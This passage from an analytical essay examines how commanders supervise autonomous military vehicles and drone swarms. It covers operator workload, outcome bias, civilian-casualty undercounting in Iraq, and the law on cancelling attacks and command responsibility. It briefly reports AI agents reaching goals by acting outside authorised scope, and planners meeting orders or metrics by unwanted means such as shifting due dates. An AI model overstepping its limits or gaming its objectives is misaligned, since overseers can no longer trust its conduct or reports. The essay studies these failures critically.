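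Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. They looked only at the easier pictures, where participants could check the advice by eye. They estimate that when the AI was wrong, cadets followed it 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%, after adjusting for differences between the groups. The cadets switched their answers nearly twice as often for a tested adviser as for an untested one, while the younger public sample barely distinguished between the two.

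This is encouraging for armies that train people to work with AI, though the comparison can't show that training caused the difference. The cadets did better on the practice pictures, and they took the survey three years after the public did, when AI was much more familiar.

Kahn and colleagues probably overstate distrust when they report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, a rate that would make distrust a much bigger problem than overtrust. They counted people as following advice only if they switched answers, and the 516 cadet trials are about as many as all the easier rounds with AI advice, so the count seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet. Someone who identified the aircraft correctly and kept the answer after the AI agreed would then count as having rejected good advice.

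Neither experiment tested errors of omission, a limitation Kahn and colleagues acknowledge in theirs. Every participant looked at the picture, formed an opinion and then received a prompt to reconsider it. Someone monitoring a supply vehicle gets no such prompt. An experiment closer to that job would let a vehicle behave properly for an hour, then have it go wrong without an alert and count how many supervisors noticed.

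### How many vehicles one person can handle

Engineers use the term "fan-out" for the number of robots that one person can supervise while keeping performance at the required level. A common formula, from the work of the computer scientists Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich, is:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long a vehicle can safely run without attention. Interaction time is how long the operator needs to check it and give any new instructions. If each vehicle can run alone for 270 seconds and then needs 30 seconds of attention, the operator can attend to nine others before the first needs help again, for a total of ten. If rougher ground cuts the neglect time to 60 seconds, the operator has time for only two others, for a total of three.

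The formula assumes that the vehicles need help one after another and that the operator moves between them instantly. In practice, an operator who turns to a vehicle after several minutes has to work out what it has been doing. If that takes 15 seconds, each visit lasts 45 seconds, and the operator can handle seven vehicles instead of ten. Two vehicles may also need help at the same moment, and while a lorry can wait half a minute at a junction, a munition diving at a target can't.

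The neglect time is also hard to know in advance. Engineers can measure how long a vehicle usually runs before it gets stuck, but nobody can predict when a funeral procession will turn onto its road. The formula therefore works better for keeping vehicles busy than for preventing rare disasters.

Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, doubt that anyone can set a universal limit, because the limit depends on the task, the interface and how the robots behave. They studied what happens when the number of robots changes during a mission. In two online experiments, 34 people watched seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones, in four colours, flying across a map. One drone vanished partway through, and the viewer had to name its colour and rate the mental effort.

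Adding or removing two drones between clips made little difference to accuracy. People did worse after an increase of eight drones, and better after a decrease of eight, than when the number stayed the same. After small reductions, people said they felt some relief, but they tended to rate the smaller group as at least as demanding as when the number hadn't changed, perhaps because they still felt the strain of the harder clip. A supervisor who takes over a colleague's eight drones mid-mission may therefore do worse than one who had the same total from the start. But the participants were members of the public and the clips lasted seven seconds. Hunt and colleagues also note that software can do most such monitoring, which leaves people to assign tasks and deal with new problems.

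### One commander and a swarm

The best field evidence that one person can supervise many robots comes from OFFSET, a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Julie Adams, a roboticist who worked on the programme, told IEEE Spectrum that in earlier studies, adding ground robots had raised people's workload and often reduced overall performance. One OFFSET team nevertheless built its system so that a single operator could command more than 150 vehicles, according to *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023).

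Adams worked with another team and measured its commanders during the final exercise, at Fort Campbell in November 2021. Drones and small ground vehicles searched a mock town for printed tags that stood for civilians, enemies, bombs and intelligence. The commander worked inside a building, could not see the swarm directly, and wore a virtual reality headset that showed the town as a model on a table. The swarm followed a mission plan written in advance. The commander started the plan's phases and added orders, such as to survey a building. Software could choose which vehicles to send. The vehicles planned their own routes and tried to clear their own traffic jams.

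In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) conclude that one person can supervise such a swarm. Every five seconds they estimated the commander's workload from heart rate, breathing, posture, speech and noise. Of 12,181 usable estimates, 377 (about 3%) crossed the threshold for overload. The commanders completed their missions, often in difficult conditions.

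This result comes from only two commanders, both of whom had helped develop the system and used it for several hours a week. On the main days with one commander, 81 to 93 of the vehicles were real and software simulated the rest. Other team members changed batteries, monitored safety and ran the communications. Adams and colleagues expected visual workload to be among the commander's heaviest burdens, but they estimated it with a model because the headset left no room for an eye tracker.

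Even so, one person directed far more vehicles than the earlier studies would have predicted. The fan-out formula helps explain this, because the commander dealt mostly with groups and tasks. A single order could occupy dozens of vehicles, which made the interaction time per vehicle very short. But a commander who sends thirty drones to survey a street may know only what the group is supposed to be doing, not what any one drone has just flown past.

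### Whether low workload means understanding

A commander with a low workload may be relaxed because he knows everything is going well, or because he hasn't noticed that something is going badly. The sensors at Fort Campbell couldn't distinguish between these cases, and the commanders' ratings of their own workload, stress and fatigue didn't measure what they knew about the swarm.

For example, two commanders were sharing the swarm on the afternoon of 18 November, during the last exercise, when they lost communication with their vehicles at about 2.35 p.m. The team began restarting the vehicles at 2.42. At 2.40, the estimated workload of the one commander who wore working sensors was the lowest of the ten values reported for that shift, because he could do almost nothing. Judged by workload alone, those minutes would look like some of the easiest supervision of the exercise.

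The previous day, a single commander launched a plan while his display wasn't receiving the vehicles' positions. Almost at once, drones of an older model began falling out of the sky, possibly because of strong wind. The commander could order them home only after the team restored the data some minutes later. His workload rose this time, partly because colleagues were urging him to bring the drones back, but it didn't affect whether he could see them.

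Some of the highest workloads came when a commander was trying to understand what was happening to the drones. On 16 November, in front of visiting dignitaries, workload peaked as the commander tried to find out which drones were still stuck and whether the returning ones had finished their tasks or been "killed" by a simulated enemy. The longest overload of that shift, more than three and a half minutes, came as the commander tried to work out how many vehicles were still active. A commander could therefore keep workload down by not investigating, so a low average workload may be a bad sign among supervisors who don't investigate.

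Researchers could test this better by freezing the display at random moments and asking the commander where the vehicles are, what they will do next and which ones are in trouble. Psychologists already use this method to study pilots. Using it alongside staged faults would show whether a commander of a hundred robots is supervising them or mainly launching them.

### Showing operators the machine's reasons

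Software can improve operators' understanding by explaining its choices. In an experiment published in 2016, Joseph Mercado and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory tested software that recommended plans for a team of uncrewed vehicles. Its preferred plan was sometimes the wrong one. The screen showed the plans alone, with the reasons for them, or with both the reasons and the likely outcomes, including how uncertain those outcomes were. With more of this information, operators became better at accepting good plans and rejecting bad ones. They took no longer to decide, and their workload didn't rise.

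More explanation doesn't always help. Julia Wright and colleagues, also working with the Army laboratory, had people supervise a convoy while software suggested route changes. People relied on the software less blindly when it gave its reasons, but the benefit faded when it added details they found hard to interpret. Kahn and colleagues similarly conclude from a recent review of research on automation bias that the best designs get people to check the output themselves, and that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust.

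In these experiments, people judged a plan when the software presented it, so the results apply best before a mission or when the software requests approval during one. The evacuation vehicle's message about the fallen tree, which included its reasons and the casualty's condition, is a good example of what to send. According to the British inquiry, the Patriot software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were too broad, and a display showing how loosely the Tornado fitted them might have given the crew a reason to wait. But an explanation wouldn't reveal the minefield, because the vehicle would give sensible reasons for driving across the grass.

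### Speed, number and connection

Some engagements leave a supervisor no time to intervene. The former pilot in Technology and Society says that even a fully attentive person needs about half a second to see something and react, and much longer to understand it. Pilots can redirect camera-equipped munitions in the last moments, but she thinks time pressure and stress make errors likely.

Supervising the fastest weapons can end a malfunction, but it probably won't prevent the first wrong shot. Schraagen notes in *Bounded Autonomy* that crews supervise close-in naval guns such as the Phalanx in real time and could physically disable one that stopped obeying commands. Even a working gun will fire at a friendly aircraft that matches its preset criteria, so the crew has to protect friendly aircraft mainly through the gun's settings and the decision to switch it on.

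The time problem gets worse as one operator supervises more vehicles. An operator who checks ten vehicles for 30 seconds each, in turn, may look away from a drone just before it goes wrong and not look back for four and a half minutes. At 100 kilometres an hour, the drone covers 7.5 kilometres in that time. An alert would bring the operator back sooner if the drone detected the problem. The same rota would be adequate for ten lorries designed to stop in uncertain situations. One person can supervise a large swarm as a set of groups and tasks, but cannot be expected to notice when an individual drone misidentifies something.

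The supervisor also needs a working two-way link and must know when the display is out of date, because a frozen display can look like an uneventful mission. When jamming cuts the link, as it often does in Ukraine, even a skilled operator can't supervise the system. A weak link may be enough for a slow vehicle that can wait for a reply, but not for a drone thirty seconds from its target.

Monitoring works best when there are only a few slow vehicles, the link is dependable, and the supervisor has another source of information and enough to do to stay alert. A supply run behind the front could meet these conditions, as could the medical evacuation for most of its route. Monitoring is hardest when large numbers of fast weapons search a wide area under jamming, and these are the missions critics of autonomy most want a person to watch. Assigning a supervisor to them wouldn't make them much safer,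 though it would mean someone could be blamed if they went wrong.

Many missions fall in between, and for those a commander can test how well an operator monitors a group of vehicles. During an exercise, the staff could make one vehicle leave its route without an alert, at a time the operator doesn't expect, and record how long the operator takes to stop it. If the operator usually needs two minutes and the vehicle could do serious harm in one, the commander should reduce the number of vehicles, slow them down or tighten their limits before the real mission.

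## Whether a met objective shows that the plan was carried out acceptably

When nobody can usefully watch a mission, the commander still learns how it ended. Under outcome acceptance, the commander treats that as enough, inferring that a system that met its objective acted acceptably along the way. This inference is sometimes sound, as when an uncrewed boat maps an empty stretch of seabed and little needs checking beyond the map's accuracy. It is much weaker when the system can do harm that the objective doesn't cover.

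### When an organisation can manage by results

Businesses face a similar choice with their employees. Ouchi's (1979) *A Conceptual Framework for the Design of Organizational Control Mechanisms* describes a parts distributor with 22 people in its purchasing department and about 1,400 in its warehouse. The purchasing department bought about 100,000 different items a year. Its buyers asked several manufacturers for prices, so their manager could mostly just check whether they had kept costs down. The warehouse had no test that simple, so its foremen had to watch how people picked and packed.

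Ouchi argues that the right method of control depends on how well managers can measure results and how well they understand the steps that produce them. In a tin-can plant, managers know every step, so they can be sure of the cans by watching the machines. The owner of a fashion boutique can't write rules for choosing dresses that will sell, but can see each buyer's sales, markdowns and profits. A research laboratory can use neither approach, because nobody can prescribe the steps to a discovery and its value may take decades to appear. It has to choose people who have absorbed the right values through long training.

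The Apollo moon programme could have used either approach, because its engineers understood every step and could easily see whether the capsule returned. Ouchi says it made sense to have hundreds of controllers follow each step because even one failure would have been unacceptable. A commander may likewise want to know how a weapon behaves on the way to its target, even if its results are easy to see, because the first bad result could be a massacre.

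Ouchi's distinctions work well for delegated missions, though he wasn't writing about autonomous systems, if "results" means everything the system did and not only whether it met its objective. For a supply run on mapped roads behind the front, the commander can see when the cargo arrived and engineers can say what a proper journey looks like, so checking either the results or the journey might be enough. A drone that hunts enemy warships in an otherwise empty sea is more like the boutique, because nobody can list the right moves in advance. But there is so little else to hit that a commander who knows what it struck knows most of what matters.

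A drone that searches a town for rocket launchers is more like the laboratory. The commander can't specify the right action for every street, and may see a wrecked launcher without learning who was in the house behind it. With human troops, armed forces deal with this partly as a laboratory does, through selection and years of training in what a soldier must not do. Ouchi gives the US Marine Corps as an example of an organisation that forces its values on recruits. A commander who sends a machine instead loses much of that protection on the kind of mission where he or she can learn least from the results.

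Managers may also measure results for reasons unrelated to how informative the results are. An earlier study by Ouchi, *Organizational Control*, covered employees at five levels of hierarchy and concluded that supervising behaviour and measuring output are not substitutes for each other. Managers supervised behaviour when they knew which methods worked, and measured output when they needed to show evidence of performance. Commanders need such evidence too, and a count of successful missions is easy to report up the chain of command.

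### How success colours a review

A commander who reads the full record may still judge the system's conduct too kindly after a success. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate the thinking behind a series of medical decisions, from −3 for incorrect and inexcusable to 3 for clearly correct. In one case, a doctor chose to operate on a 55-year-old man with heart trouble. The operation would relieve the man's pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but it killed 8% of patients. The students rated the decision 0.85 on average when the man survived and −0.05 when he died, although the doctor had known the same facts in both versions.

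Across all the matched cases, the students rated the decision higher after a success in 44% of pairs, higher after a failure in 9%, and equally in the rest. Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether outcomes ought to count. Seven said no, but they also showed the bias.

The students may have suspected that the doctor knew something they didn't, so Baron and Hershey gave 40 other students a set of gambles settled by a fair roulette wheel. In one, a man turned down a guaranteed $200 for an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, the students rated his choice 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he lost. In another experiment, Baron and Hershey used ratings of decisions only from people who said that outcomes shouldn't matter, and still found a gap of about three points on the same scale.

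These experiments used small groups of students judging invented cases, not officers reviewing missions. But *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) repeated the first experiment in a preregistered study of 692 online participants and found the effect again. The bias is modest and matters most for borderline decisions, where a lucky outcome can turn mild disapproval into approval.

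Baron and Hershey accept that a disaster can be a reason to suspect a bad decision when a reviewer doesn't know what the decision-maker knew. They also observe that people don't usually set up inquiries into policies that turned out well. Reviewers have less reason to rely on the outcome when the decision was made by an autonomous system, because its log may contain much of what it had detected when it chose. An armed force could have a reviewer judge the decision from the log up to that moment, before learning how the mission ended. In the evacuation story, the reviewer would assess the detour without knowing that the soldier reached surgery.

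### Holding people to account for results or for process

Judging commanders by results might make them better at their jobs, and some evidence supports this. Psychologists distinguish outcome accountability, in which people answer for what they achieve, from process accountability, in which they justify their methods. *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) reports that most earlier researchers preferred process accountability. Experiments had suggested that people who answered for results thought less carefully and clung to failing investments. But those experiments mostly lasted one session and used stable tasks in which the best method fairly reliably produced good results.

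Chang and colleagues ran a ten-month forecasting tournament in which more than a thousand people could answer up to 137 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a given date. People judged on their accuracy forecast better than people judged on whether they followed good forecasting practice, and the gap grew over time. Those judged on practice were better at passing on useful knowledge. A group judged on both was more accurate than the group judged only on practice, and shared knowledge better than the group judged only on accuracy.

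Other research is less clear. *The Effect of Outcome vs. Process Accountability-Focus on Performance* (2022) pooled nine experiments, including the tournament, and found no significant difference overall. Outcome accountability did better on complex tasks and process accountability on simple ones, but results varied widely within each type of task. A table of group sizes also contains apparent errors, including an experiment with nobody in its process group. One of the pooled papers, *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (de Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga, 2011), reports that process accountability consistently improved judgement in simple tasks but that the advantage didn't extend to complex ones. *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use* (Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen) reports experiments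 in which having to explain one's reasoning changed neither how accurate people's judgements were nor which strategies they used.

The tournament is limited evidence for outcome acceptance, even though much military planning is complex. A forecaster's score includes nearly everything that matters about a forecast, and forecasting itself hurts nobody, whereas a commander's success rate leaves out the people harmed along the way. Commanders who answer only for met objectives have a reason to choose better systems and plan better missions, but no reason to open a log that can only get them into trouble. Judging commanders on both results and process looks more promising, though Chang and colleagues tested that arrangement for accuracy and shared knowledge, not for preventing harm.

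### Air strikes that hit their targets

Commanders can usually tell whether a bomb hit the building they chose, but have more trouble finding out whom it killed. In *The Uncounted*, the journalists Khan and Gopal (2017) measured this difference for the American-led air war against Islamic State (ISIS) in Iraq. People ordered these strikes, so the findings concern how armed forces assess results, not how machines behave.

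Khan and Gopal visited every site in three areas of Nineveh province that they could identify as hit from the air under ISIS rule, 103 in all. They went door to door, interviewed witnesses, searched the rubble for bomb fragments and signs of fighters, and compared satellite images from before and after the strikes. They found that one strike in five had killed civilians. According to the coalition's data, 89 of its more than 14,000 strikes in Iraq had killed civilians, or about one in 157.

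On these figures, strikes killed civilians 31 times as often as the coalition acknowledged. The comparison is inexact, because the coalition's rate covers the whole country and Iraqi aircraft may have carried out some of the 103 strikes. But a stricter count also shows a large gap. The coalition's analysts matched 30 of the sites to within 50 metres of a strike in their log, and six of those strikes had killed at least 21 civilians. Thirty strikes are too few for a precise rate, but the usual 95% confidence interval for six in thirty starts at about 8%, some twelve times the coalition's figure. Khan told Airwars, a group that monitors civilian casualties, that the coalition had acknowledged none of those 21 deaths, nor any of the 75 in the full sample (*Counting the Uncounted*, 2017).

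In one of the cases, from September 2015, the coalition posted a video of two direct hits near Mosul, with a caption saying that it had destroyed a car-bomb factory. The strike met its objective if that was to destroy the two buildings, but they were the homes of Basim Razzo and his brother. The bombs killed the brother, Razzo's wife and daughter, and a nephew. Planners had mistaken the houses for an ISIS headquarters after watching 95 minutes of drone footage that showed no weapons and no overtly suspicious activity.

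Within six weeks, an internal assessment had concluded that the coalition had probably killed civilians. But the deaths stayed out of the public count for more than a year, which a spokesman blamed on "an administrative oversight". An investigation later found that the targeting process "remains sound". By then, the drone footage had been lost because of an equipment error.

The way the coalition checked its strikes helps explain why it missed so much. Pilots and other officials watched video afterwards and began an assessment if they saw a civilian or signs of one, but such video doesn't show a family asleep under a roof. The coalition didn't routinely send investigators to the ground, citing access and security. It compared outside allegations with its strike log, but the log had gaps. It listed only one of several strikes made within an hour around the main bridge in the town of Qaiyara.

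When critics challenged the coalition's casualty figures, its former commander, Lieutenant General Stephen Townsend, replied that they couldn't carry out assessments as detailed as the coalition's and often relied on questionable sources. The coalition did have video and intelligence that outsiders couldn't see. But Lieutenant General Jeffrey Harrigian, who commanded US air forces in the region, told Khan and Gopal that "we see what we see from altitude" and that getting at the truth also required people on the ground.

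An autonomous drone's report would have the same weakness, and there would be no pilot to mention a car that drove up just before impact. A strike that kills three people in a side street may never become known if the report omits the deaths, although disasters as large as the strike on the school in Minab become known regardless of what the report says.

### What a hundred clean missions prove

Suppose a unit's autonomous vehicle has met its objective on all 100 of its missions, and nobody has reported a violation, such as driving through a forbidden area. If the true violation rate is *p* and the missions are alike, the chance of 100 missions without a violation is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰. At a rate of 3%, that chance is just under 5%. The commander can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3%, as long as somebody would have noticed every violation.

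If people notice only one violation in five, the chance that a mission leads to a report is 0.2 × *p*. The clean record then shows only that 0.2 × *p* is below about 3%, so *p* could be as high as about 15%, with the vehicle breaking its limits on one mission in seven. If people notice one violation in thirty, *p* could be nearly 90%, and the clean record is almost no evidence that the vehicle stays within its limits.

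Commanders seldom know what share of violations people notice, and the share differs from one kind of violation to another. Villagers will complain about a vehicle that knocks down a wall, but they may not complain about one that films the inside of their homes. If nobody notices a certain kind of violation, commanders can't learn how often it happens, even from ten thousand missions with no reported violations. The calculation also works only if the vehicle and its surroundings stay much the same, so the old record becomes a poorer guide after a software update or a move from desert to city.

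Reading the logs is a better use of effort than counting more successes. If an inspector picks 20 missions at random, examines their logs thoroughly and finds no violation, the 95% upper bound on the violation rate is about 14%. That is slightly lower than the bound from 100 missions with no reported violations when people notice one violation in five, and it doesn't depend on a guess about what people notice. Lowering the bound to 3% takes about 100 clean logs, and lowering it to 1% takes about 300. The inspector must still be able to recognise a violation from what the vehicle's sensors recorded.

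### Goals met by unwanted means

A stated goal is a test of the final situation. Many plans may pass it, and the commander has only a few of them in mind when giving the order. Planning software that compares plans by time, fuel and chance of success will choose the one with the best score, even if the commander would have refused it. A vehicle ordered to bring ammunition to a platoon by noon might drive through a camp of displaced families because this saves eleven minutes. This could happen without any malfunction, because nothing in the order counted against a route through the camp.

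A system can also satisfy a measure without achieving the measure's purpose. Software told to halve the number of overdue repairs could simply move the due dates. People do this too. *Do aggressive goals drive unethical behavior?* (W. P. Carey School of Business, 2016) reports that leaders in the US Veterans Health Administration used a fake list to meet an ambitious waiting-list goal, in a scandal that broke in 2014. *Goal Setting as a Motivator of Unethical Behavior* (Schweitzer, Ordóñez and Douma, 2004) found in a laboratory experiment that people who had missed a goal were more likely to behave unethically than people trying to do their best, whether or not money was at stake. The link was especially strong for people who fell just short of their goal.

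The comparison with people has limits, because people who cheat usually know it, and conscience or fear of punishment may stop them. Planning software can carry out an order in a way the commander didn't want without being tempted to cheat, if the order differs from what the commander wanted and the software has enough freedom to act on that difference. In 2026, AI agents reached goals by acting outside the scope that people had authorised. A more capable planner considers more plans and is likely to find more ways to meet an order without doing what the commander wanted, though it may also be better at working out what that was.

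### Writing the limits into the objective

The commander could write the limits into the objective. "Deliver the ammunition by noon" would become "deliver the ammunition by noon, stay out of the marked areas and keep 50 metres away from civilians". A vehicle that drove through the camp would then have failed, even if it arrived early. A met objective would mean acceptable conduct if the objective included everything the commander cared about and somebody reliably checked all of it.

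But somebody has to think of each limit before the mission. Ouchi points out that no organisation can write rules for every situation its employees might face. It can write a fairly small set that covers 90% of events, and leave superiors to settle the other 10% as they arise. A vehicle without a radio link can't refer those cases to a superior, so it has to stop or rely on its software. The commander could add a general limit, such as "do nothing that I would forbid", but then somebody has to judge afterwards whether the vehicle stayed within it.

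Somebody also has to detect any breach of the limits. A vehicle that misclassifies the camp's tents as parked lorries will drive between them and report that it kept to all its limits. The commander will learn of the error only if someone looks at the images or the families complain.

Limits on where and when a vehicle operates are easier to check. A separate position recorder can show whether it left its area or arrived late, and simple software can compare its track with a map after every mission. But to check a limit on harm to civilians, someone has to establish who was there and what happened to them. The coalition in Iraq often failed to do this, even with drones, pilots' video and a staff of analysts. A commander who wants to know whether a system met an objective that includes such a limit must have someone examine how the system acted, which means judging the mission by more than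 its outcome.

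## What the law requires during execution, and when it can punish a commander who did not look

A commander who accepts that an objective was met without examining how it was met is often reasoning poorly, but isn't necessarily breaking the law. The law of war sets out what armed forces must do before and during an attack, while international criminal law determines which failures a court can punish. A commander can break the law of war without committing an international crime.

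Suppose a commander sends an armed drone to find and destroy rocket launchers in a valley from six in the morning until noon. No civilians are in the valley at launch. At ten, families fleeing a battle elsewhere begin to drive through it. The drone has a working video link and an operator is free to watch, but the commander has told him to leave the screen off. The drone destroys a launcher and a farm lorry with a family aboard.

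### The duty to call off an attack

The main rules are in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. More than 170 states have joined it. The United States and Israel have not, but the ICRC regards the duties described here as customary law, which binds them anyway.

Article 57 begins by requiring "constant care" to spare civilians during military operations. These include troop movements as well as attacks, so the duty may apply to an uncrewed supply vehicle that drives through a camp of displaced families.

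Most of the article concerns attacks, which the Protocol defines as acts of violence against the adversary. People who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must take feasible precautions when choosing weapons and methods to minimize harm to civilians. They must not attack if they expect that harm to be excessive compared with the military advantage. When Britain and several other states ratified the Protocol, they declared that "feasible" means practicable or practically possible in the circumstances, taking military and humanitarian considerations into account.

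Because facts may change after the decision to attack, the article adds that an attack "shall be cancelled or suspended if it becomes apparent" that the target is not military or has special protection, or that the harm would be excessive. It doesn't specify who must do this, but the ICRC's commentary on the Protocol applies the duty above all to those carrying out the attack, such as a pilot who sees patients outside a supposed barracks. A drone has no pilot on board, so the duty falls on whoever can still stop the attack.

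The drone itself can't owe the duty. *A Weapon is No Subordinate* (Spadaro, 2023) and the US military's legal manual both state that the law of war binds people, not weapons. A drone could help people comply, for instance by breaking off an attack when it detects a red cross, but a person has to decide whether that safeguard is good enough.

### What "becomes apparent" demands

Lawyers can read the duty to cancel in two ways. On the narrow reading, it binds only people who have the information. The commander must call off the search if she learns about the families, but the duty never arises if nobody does. This reading fits the rule's wording, because a fact that nobody has noticed hasn't become apparent. It also fits practice, since armies have long fired shells that they can't recall. States that want to exercise human judgement through design, planning and limits, an approach Israel argued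 for at the UN talks, have good reason to prefer this reading.

On the broad reading, the attacker must also keep the means to find out whether the attack should be cancelled. Constant care has to continue after launch, and a commander could otherwise escape the duty to cancel by switching off a screen. Spadaro reasons similarly about training. No rule expressly requires commanders to understand their weapons, but she thinks the duty of constant care implies it. The same duty could also imply that commanders must keep a source of information during the attack, though Spadaro doesn't go that far.

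Bo, Bruun and Boulanin (2022) report in *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* that major questions remain unresolved about what the law of war requires here, especially about how people and machines must interact.

### A missile that cannot be recalled

Suppose a missile needs eight minutes to reach an enemy command post and has neither a camera nor a receiver. Three minutes after launch, an observer reports children entering the building. The problem has become apparent on either reading, but nobody can cancel the attack.

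If the broad reading required every attacker to be able to watch and stop a weapon, it would forbid this missile and most artillery, and hardly any state would accept that. A more workable version applies the duty when the commander chooses the weapon. If she also had a missile that her crew could divert, and people often went in and out of the building, she should have used that one. If she had no such missile, she had to consider before launch how likely the situation was to change within eight minutes.

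Supporters of the narrow reading can accept all of this, because the duties to verify the target and choose suitable weapons apply before launch anyway. So the two readings lead to nearly the same result for a short flight to a fixed target. The commander has no duty to monitor the missile, but she must take the loss of control into account when she decides to fire it.

### A system that searches for hours

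The readings lead to different results for the drone in the valley. On the narrow reading, the commander had no duty to cancel because neither she nor the operator knew about the families. She may still have planned badly if she could have foreseen their arrival, since her precautions had to cover all six hours. But if no one could have foreseen it, leaving the screen off broke no rule and even made her legally safer, because knowing about the families could have given her a duty to cancel.

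On the broad reading, she should have had the operator watch the feed or at least check it regularly, because this was feasible and took almost no effort. If the enemy had jammed the link, watching would not have been feasible, and she would have needed other precautions, such as a shorter search, a lookout on the road or an automatic end to the mission when contact failed.

What counts as the attack is also disputed. If it is the whole six-hour search, the commander can argue that she verified the target area at six o'clock and that the attack then continued. If each strike is a separate attack, someone has to make sure that each target is lawful, or have good reason to trust the drone to do so. The Protocol's definition favours the second view, because nothing violent happens while the drone is circling. But the commander made her last decision at six, so that check had to be good enough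 for a strike at ten. A longer search makes it harder to claim that one check was everything feasible.

The broad reading is more convincing for long searches, provided that it requires only what is "feasible". It gives "constant" meaning and doesn't reward a commander for avoiding information. It doesn't create a duty to monitor every delegated plan. Limits alone may be enough for a short search over empty sea, but a commander who sends a drone over a road for six hours, with a good link and an idle operator, has little excuse for not checking.

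Choosing not to know protects a commander on the narrow reading, but on the broad reading it may breach the law. Even if it does, an international court probably couldn't convict her for it. Spadaro explains that failing to take precautions is not an international crime, though it can make the state responsible. Bo and colleagues add that states have not agreed on an international definition of the war crime of indiscriminate attack. National military law may punish neglect of duty, but an international prosecutor who charges the commander with a war crime has to prove more than a failure to look.

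### Intent, knowledge and recklessness

The International Criminal Court (ICC) tries individuals for war crimes under the Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that created it. The Statute makes it a crime to intentionally direct attacks against civilians, and a separate crime to launch an attack knowing that it will cause clearly excessive harm to them. Unless a particular rule provides otherwise, the prosecutor must prove both intent and knowledge. A person intends a result if she means to cause it or is aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events".

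ICC judges interpret that awareness as virtual certainty. In the case of the Congolese militia leader Germain Katanga, quoted by Buchan and Tsagourias (2020) in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility*, the court explained that it must be nearly impossible for the person to envisage the result not happening. A commander who launches a weapon intending to kill civilians, or knowing that it will, meets this standard. But Buchan and Tsagourias think that a commander usually does not meet it when the weapon makes its own targeting decisions in a complex, changing environment.

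The commander in the valley falls well short of that standard. Even if she had thought there was a one in ten chance of hitting a civilian vehicle, she would still have expected the mission not to hit one.

Much therefore depends on whether recklessness, which means consciously taking an unjustified risk, is enough for a conviction. Buchan and Tsagourias read the Rome Statute as excluding it, citing the ICC's 2012 judgment against another Congolese militia leader, Thomas Lubanga. But the Protocol makes "wilful" attacks on civilians a grave breach, and Spadaro notes that the ICRC's commentary takes this word to include recklessness. Bo and colleagues describe the question as still disputed, and reopened by the unpredictability of autonomous weapons. If recklessness were enough, a court could convict a commander who knew that her drone confused lorries with launchers and that families might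 use the road, but sent it anyway with the screen off. A commander who had never thought about the risk would be at most negligent.

Commanders can also be guilty of ordering a crime. The leading authority is *Prosecutor v. Tihomir Blaskic* (2004), an appeal judgment from the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY). In the early 1990s, Blaškić commanded Bosnian Croat forces fighting the Bosnian Muslim army in central Bosnia. In 2000, the trial judges convicted him on 19 counts and sentenced him to 45 years in prison. They held that a person is guilty of ordering crimes if they order an act, know of a risk that crimes will result and accept that risk.

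The appeal judges compared this test with national law. The US Model Penal Code defines recklessness in terms of a "substantial and unjustifiable" risk. Australia's High Court had ruled that an unintended killing can be murder if the killer knew that death or serious injury was probable, not just possible. German courts require only that the person is aware that the result is possible and not completely remote, and comes to terms with it.

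The appeal judges decided that the trial judges' standard was too low. Violations are always possible in war, so under that standard every commander who issued an order could have been guilty. The appeal judges required the commander to be aware of a "substantial likelihood" that someone would commit a crime in carrying out the order. A substantial likelihood is easier to prove than virtual certainty, but it has to be the likelihood of a crime and not only of an accident. A test report showing that the drone mistakes two lorries in five for launchers would prove a high risk to civilians, but it wouldn't by itself prove that the operator was likely to commit a war crime.

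Under all these rules on direct liability, ignorance is usually a good defence. The court looks at what the commander intended and knew when she acted, so failing to watch afterwards does little to establish her guilt. The hardest case is a commander who strongly suspects that the drone will hit civilians and refuses to read the test report so that she can deny knowing. Many national courts treat this "wilful blindness" as knowledge. The Rome Statute doesn't mention it, and a suspicion she avoided confirming may fall short of virtual certainty.

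### Command responsibility

A commander who neither intended nor ordered a crime may still be liable for failing to deal with it. Command responsibility grew out of the trials after the Second World War, and states later wrote versions of it into Additional Protocol I, the statutes of the UN tribunals and Article 28 of the Rome Statute. The prosecutor must prove that:

- the accused was a superior with effective control over subordinates;
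- the subordinates committed a crime or were about to;
- the superior knew of it, or met a lower standard of knowledge that differs between courts;
- the superior failed to take necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or punish it.

This form of liability covers omissions, so it seems to suit a commander who left the screen off. But judges disagree about what the commander is guilty of. Article 28 makes commanders responsible for their subordinates' crimes. In *Halilović*, another case from the former Yugoslavia, the trial judges said the law makes a commander responsible only for his own failure to act, in proportion to the gravity of those crimes. Buchan and Tsagourias prefer the *Halilović* view, which makes it easier to apply the rule when the "subordinate" is a machine and can't be guilty of anything.

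### Whether a weapon can be a subordinate

Buchan and Tsagourias write about cyber weapons, but their argument would also apply to drones. They say a commander's relationship with an autonomous weapon resembles her relationship with soldiers, because both operate within an organised system of command and control. She can give the weapon orders, change its instructions, supervise it and withdraw it.

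The legal test is effective control, which means the material ability to prevent or punish crimes. Buchan and Tsagourias think a commander has it when the weapon has narrow targets and a short time limit, or when the commander can follow the weapon live and abort the mission. They are less sure when the weapon acts too quickly for the commander to intervene or operates beyond the commander's reach. Their example is Stuxnet, a computer worm that destroyed centrifuges at Iran's Natanz nuclear facility. Natanz had no connection to the internet, so the worm's operators couldn't communicate with it once it was inside.

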